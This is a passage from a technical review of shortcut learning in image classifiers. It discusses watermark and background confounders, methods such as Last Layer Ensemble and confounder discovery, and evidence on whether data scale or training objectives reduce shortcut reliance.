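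Alavi also tested the rule on bird photographs in which the background matched the species group 95% of the time and a watermark matched it 90% of the time. Training on images with randomised backgrounds lowered accuracy on misleading watermarks from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomising the watermark instead lowered accuracy on misleading backgrounds from 91.9% to 86.2%. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 66.5% to 93.4% with randomised backgrounds, 85.8% with randomised watermarks and 98.2% with both randomised. Alavi, the preprint's only author, discloses that AI tools drafted the proofs and helped to design and run the experiments.

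The linear model missed one effect in a harder test with four artificial cues on pictures of cats and dogs. Images whose misleading cues had all been corrected should have been unaffected by further corrections, but they lost 8.5 points on average. The network could not always recognise the animal, and the remaining helpful cues had led it to the right answer on some of those images. *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for mitigating several shortcuts at once, also reports unexplained interactions and leaves them to future work.

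The order in which a network learns shortcuts also matters, at least for methods that infer groups from an early model's errors. On UrbanCars, the network learned the background shortcut first and the object shortcut soon after. One such method, Just Train Twice, scored 88% on misleading backgrounds and 83% on misleading objects when the early model trained for one pass through the data. With two passes, it scored 71% and 89%. A developer who did not know about both shortcuts would have no reason to prefer either stopping point.

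### The watermark on cardboard boxes

Li and colleagues found a naturally occurring shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures in the "carton" class carry a watermark in Chinese characters, often the name of a carton factory. None of the carton pictures in the validation set do. A standard ResNet-50 recognised only 48% of the validation cartons, compared with 76% of all validation images.

Their second test, ImageNet-W, overlays a transparent Chinese watermark on every validation image. ResNet-50's overall accuracy fell from 76.1% to 49.4%, while its accuracy on cartons rose by 40 points. Across all the models they tested, overall accuracy fell by 10.7 points on average and carton accuracy rose by 26.7.

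The rise on cartons is a clearer sign of a shortcut than ResNet-50's 26.7-point loss. Wrong guesses of "carton" explain only part of that loss, because the model's average predicted probability of "carton" increased by only 7.6 percentage points across all images. The characters also cover the middle of the picture, which could cause errors even in a network that had never been trained on cartons.

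CLIP, a model trained to match web images with their captions, was also affected. Versions that classified the images without further training lost 4 to 5 points overall and gained 12 to 16 on cartons. LAION, one of the public datasets used to train such models, also contains watermarked cartons. For CLIP, the average probability of "carton" rose by at most 0.03 points over all images, so the shortcut seems to have mostly affected pictures that already looked like cartons.

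### A last layer for each shortcut

Li and colleagues' remedy, Last Layer Ensemble, needs a list of the shortcuts but no labels for individual images:

1. For each shortcut on the list, choose a way to alter it, such as pasting in another background or adding a watermark.
2. Train a separate last layer on each kind of altered image, and another on unaltered ones. All of them share one backbone.
3. Train one more classifier to recognise which alteration an image has undergone.
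4. For a new image, combine the last layers' scores, giving more weight to those whose alteration the image resembles.

On UrbanCars, this gave 94.6% accuracy with misleading backgrounds, 94.0% with misleading objects and 90.8% with both. On ImageNet, they compared it with altering one shortcut at a time. The table shows how many points of accuracy a ResNet-50 lost in each test.

| Loss of accuracy (points) | Watermark added | Texture replaced | Background from another class |
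|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 25.4 | 69.4 | 5.2 |
| Watermark altered in training | 5.8 | 69.3 | 5.3 |
| Texture altered in training | 25.9 | 64.0 | 5.7 |
| Background altered in training | 25.0 | 68.4 | 4.7 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 6.2 | 61.0 | 3.8 |

The ensemble improved all three. But the evidence that correcting one shortcut amplifies another is much weaker here than on UrbanCars. Altering the watermark increased the loss from misleading backgrounds by about 0.1 points. Altering the texture raised the gain on watermarked cartons from 30 to 36 points, but that 6-point difference is only three of the 50 carton images in the validation set.

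Li and colleagues also knew which shortcuts they were going to measure, so the alterations they used in training closely resembled those in the tests. Few developers will have this advantage.

### Variables that nobody recorded

Nobody had recorded which ImageNet pictures had watermarks, so a developer could not have supplied that variable. Other cues are hard to name, and a person filling in a data sheet would not think to list them. For example, *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) discusses shortcuts in particular frequencies (coarser or finer patterns of detail) and describes earlier research that used them to explain why networks favour texture.

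The most promising approach is to have other models propose the list. Alavi's method compares images that a classifier gets wrong or classifies with difficulty with those it classifies most confidently. A vision-language model describes both groups, and a language model turns the differences into suspected shortcuts, such as "city street". The method then edits the suspected cue in some images and checks whether the classifier's output changes more than it does after a harmless edit. If so, it retrains the classifier on edited images. The language model discards suspicions about the object itself. This supplies necessary outside knowledge, because Lin and colleagues proved that images and labels alone cannot reveal which feature is the shortcut.

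The method identified both shortcuts in UrbanCars from the mistakes alone. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 20.0% to 94.1% when ready-made edits that exactly replaced the background or object were available, and reached 72.0% with edits from an image generator. On photographs of celebrities, where gender was the shortcut for hair colour, generated edits did not help (42.8%, against 44.8% for ordinary training).

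Editing the images was harder than naming the confounders. On the datasets where Alavi could check, only 14% to 43% of the accepted edits changed the background type. Edits that change too much can do even more harm. In the bird photographs, he corrected for the background but let 5% of the edits also swap the bird without changing the label, and accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

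### More variables, more combinations

Ten yes-or-no variables have 1,024 combinations. If each variable independently matches the label 95% of the time, all ten fail to match it in about 1 image in 10 trillion. Neither rebalancing nor separate classifiers can handle this many combinations when some are so rare.

An additive model needs only ten terms for ten variables, instead of 1,024, but it assumes that the effects add up, which has to be tested. In Alavi's network for classifying cats and dogs, adding the effects of individual misleading cues almost perfectly predicted accuracy on images with several of them (R² = 0.996). The cues were simple, such as a border and a colour tint, and were placed independently of each other, so the effects may not add up as well in natural photographs.

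A developer may not need to correct for every cue. In the truck example, one uncorrected cue with odds of 3 to 1 could not outweigh the shape's 9 to 1, but several together could. When Alavi added eight cues to the cat and dog images and corrected for four, accuracy fell by 42 points on images where only the other four were misleading.

A hospital has the opposite problem from a web scraper, with dozens of recorded variables and no idea which ones matter. Zheng and Makar (2022), in *Causally motivated multi-shortcut identification & removal*, propose a way to choose among them. Their running example is diagnosing diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The records include the type of camera and the patient's age, sex and medical history. The procedure is as follows:

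1. For each variable, test whether it is still associated with the diagnosis once all the other variables are known. Drop it if it isn't.
2. Train a network on half of the data to predict the recorded variables from the image.
3. On the other half, test whether the network's output is still associated with each remaining variable, given the diagnosis and the other variables. Keep the ones for which it is.
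4. Weight the data so that the diagnosis is independent of the variables kept, and train the diagnostic model with a removal penalty.

A variable has to pass both tests because a shortcut must be linked to the diagnosis and visible in the image. A high-sugar diet may lead to the disease, but it probably leaves no mark on the retina apart from the disease. Income may be linked to the image only because richer patients go to clinics with better cameras, so once the camera is known, income adds no information. Dropping such variables makes the weighting feasible. With a yes-or-no diagnosis, ten yes-or-no variables give 2,048 combinations, but two give only eight.

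To calculate the weights, Zheng and Makar shuffle the diagnoses among patients, which breaks any link with the recorded variables. They then train a classifier to tell real records from shuffled ones, and records that look more like shuffled ones get more weight. This avoids counting combinations and also works for continuous variables such as age.

The tests can fail when two variables carry the same information. If a hospital stores the camera's name in two columns, each column is redundant once the other is known, so the first test drops both. Like Makar's earlier work, the method also assumes that the shortcuts and the diagnosis do not cause one another, which is more plausible for cameras than for age. A developer could still use the tests to shortlist variables and then supply them as controls, but the paper's guarantees would not cover that use.

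### One variable, different tasks

If the developer of a general image model removed all information about printed text from its features, a fruit sorter built on them would become more reliable, but a street sign reader would stop working. Backgrounds are also a nuisance for some tasks and useful for others, as the habitat example in the first section showed.

The usual solution is to keep all the backbone's features and correct only the last layer, which is specific to each task. This worked well on Alavi's bird photographs, where the backbone was pretrained on ImageNet. Retraining only the last layer on edited images gave 95.7% accuracy on the worst combination, against 98.2% for retraining the whole network. It failed on the cats and dogs (19.0% against 71.3%), where the backbone was trained only on the skewed data and had barely learned to recognise the animals.

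The evidence on UrbanCars conflicts. When Li and colleagues retrained the last layer with both labels, their network's accuracy was 44.5% when both cues misled. Alavi's version of the same method reached 86.9% on the worst combination. The results evidently depend a lot on how the developer implements the method.

### Tasks that nobody has chosen yet

A confounder is defined by its relation to a label, and a general backbone is trained before anyone has chosen the labels it will be used to predict. Whoever collected the captions for CLIP could not have known that somebody would use the model to recognise cartons, or that watermarks would be a confounder for that task.

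This moves the work to the developer who adapts the model, who has a label and perhaps some recorded variables, and can use the methods in the earlier sections. The backbone's developer can help by representing cues separately when later users may need to tell them apart, because a last layer cannot separate cues that the backbone has merged into one feature.

### Does more varied data solve the problem?

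Larger image collections contain more exceptions to the correlations that models use as shortcuts. A model trained on thousands of images of trucks in cities is less likely to treat streets as evidence against trucks. On this view, a developer doesn't need a list of confounders, because sufficiently varied data weaken all of them at once.

But a larger sample of the web will still show most polar bears on ice, because that correlation exists in the world. Li and colleagues reported mixed results in 2022. A backbone pretrained on 3.6 billion Instagram images lost far less accuracy on drawings and other renditions than one trained only on ImageNet (20 points against 50). With the backbone frozen, however, it lost about twice as much accuracy as the ImageNet-only model when the background came from another class (10.4 points against 5.4). Fine-tuning the whole network on ImageNet reduced that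 loss to 4.4 points.

Newer evidence is also mixed. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tested many versions of CLIP and the related model SigLIP on images with changes in properties such as scale and viewpoint. Models trained on curated data relied less on the background, and the choice of data mattered as much as model size. One of the largest models, ViT-bigG, was more accurate overall but still had a background-driven error rate of 32.7% in the scale test.

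Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (*LeVLJEPA*, 2026) trained the same network with different objectives on about 92 million captioned images. They then tested each version on ImageNet-9, which has objects pasted onto new backgrounds.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-9 | Original image | Background from the same class | Background from a random class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP's objective | 96.0% | 89.4% | 77.3% |
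| SigLIP's objective | 96.4% | 89.4% | 78.4% |

The middle column allows for the damage from cutting and pasting. Misleading backgrounds lowered scores by a further 11 to 12 points, so these encoders used the background. Kuhn and colleagues' own objective, which does not train the model to tell matching captions from mismatched ones, gave better results on this test with the same data, so variety in the data is not the only thing that matters.

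In the earlier study, a larger CLIP network trained on 400 million pairs lost only 4.5 points between the same two kinds of background. This fits the argument for scale, but the studies may have obtained predictions from their models differently. Kuhn and colleagues also trained their research models at a smaller scale than released products.

For watermarks, the kind of training seems to matter more than the amount. In *SwordBench*, Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) froze three released backbones, trained small classifiers on them for ten ImageNet classes, and then overlaid the name of a wrong class on the test images.

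| Loss of accuracy (points) | CLIP | SigLIP-2 | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cats marked "husky" | 42 | 16 | 0 |
| Goldfish marked "church" | 24 | 12 | 0 |

These numbers overstate how often the problem occurs in practice, because the researchers deliberately trained the classifiers on images marked with the correct class name and selected pairs with large losses. Each class also had only 50 test images. DINOv2's zeros are more informative, because they occurred even though training had rewarded reading the text. DINOv2 learns from images without captions, and Zaigrajew and colleagues suggest that it therefore never learned to use written words. It might still respond to the mere presence of a watermark, which was the cue for ImageNet's carton class.

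The type of network may also matter, but the evidence is inconsistent. Suhail and Sethi (2025), in *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers*, trained small networks on images with a white patch whose position always identified the class, so nothing in the training data could discourage any network from using it. Transformers, the type behind most current encoders, relied on the patch more than convolutional networks such as ResNet did. On ImageNet-W, the convolutional network did worse: ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points, while a transformer trained on ImageNet lost 8.7.

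Multimodal language models have the most varied training. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected questions that GPT-4o answered wrongly and kept those whose errors appeared to come from a spurious correlation. The resulting benchmark has one realistic question and ten synthetic ones for each of 124 such correlations. The best of 15 models available in mid-2025 answered 37.1% correctly. Because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty, this score does not estimate how often such models use shortcuts.

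Fine-tuning on synthetic examples raised accuracy to 78.4%, and the researchers conclude that training on varied shortcuts helps a model avoid new ones. If so, a developer could reduce a model's reliance on a shortcut without identifying it. But a model that had only learned to avoid the expected answer would also improve on questions selected this way, just as models gained on VQA-CP by avoiding the common training answers. Testing on ordinary questions, where the expected answer is usually right, would distinguish the two explanations.
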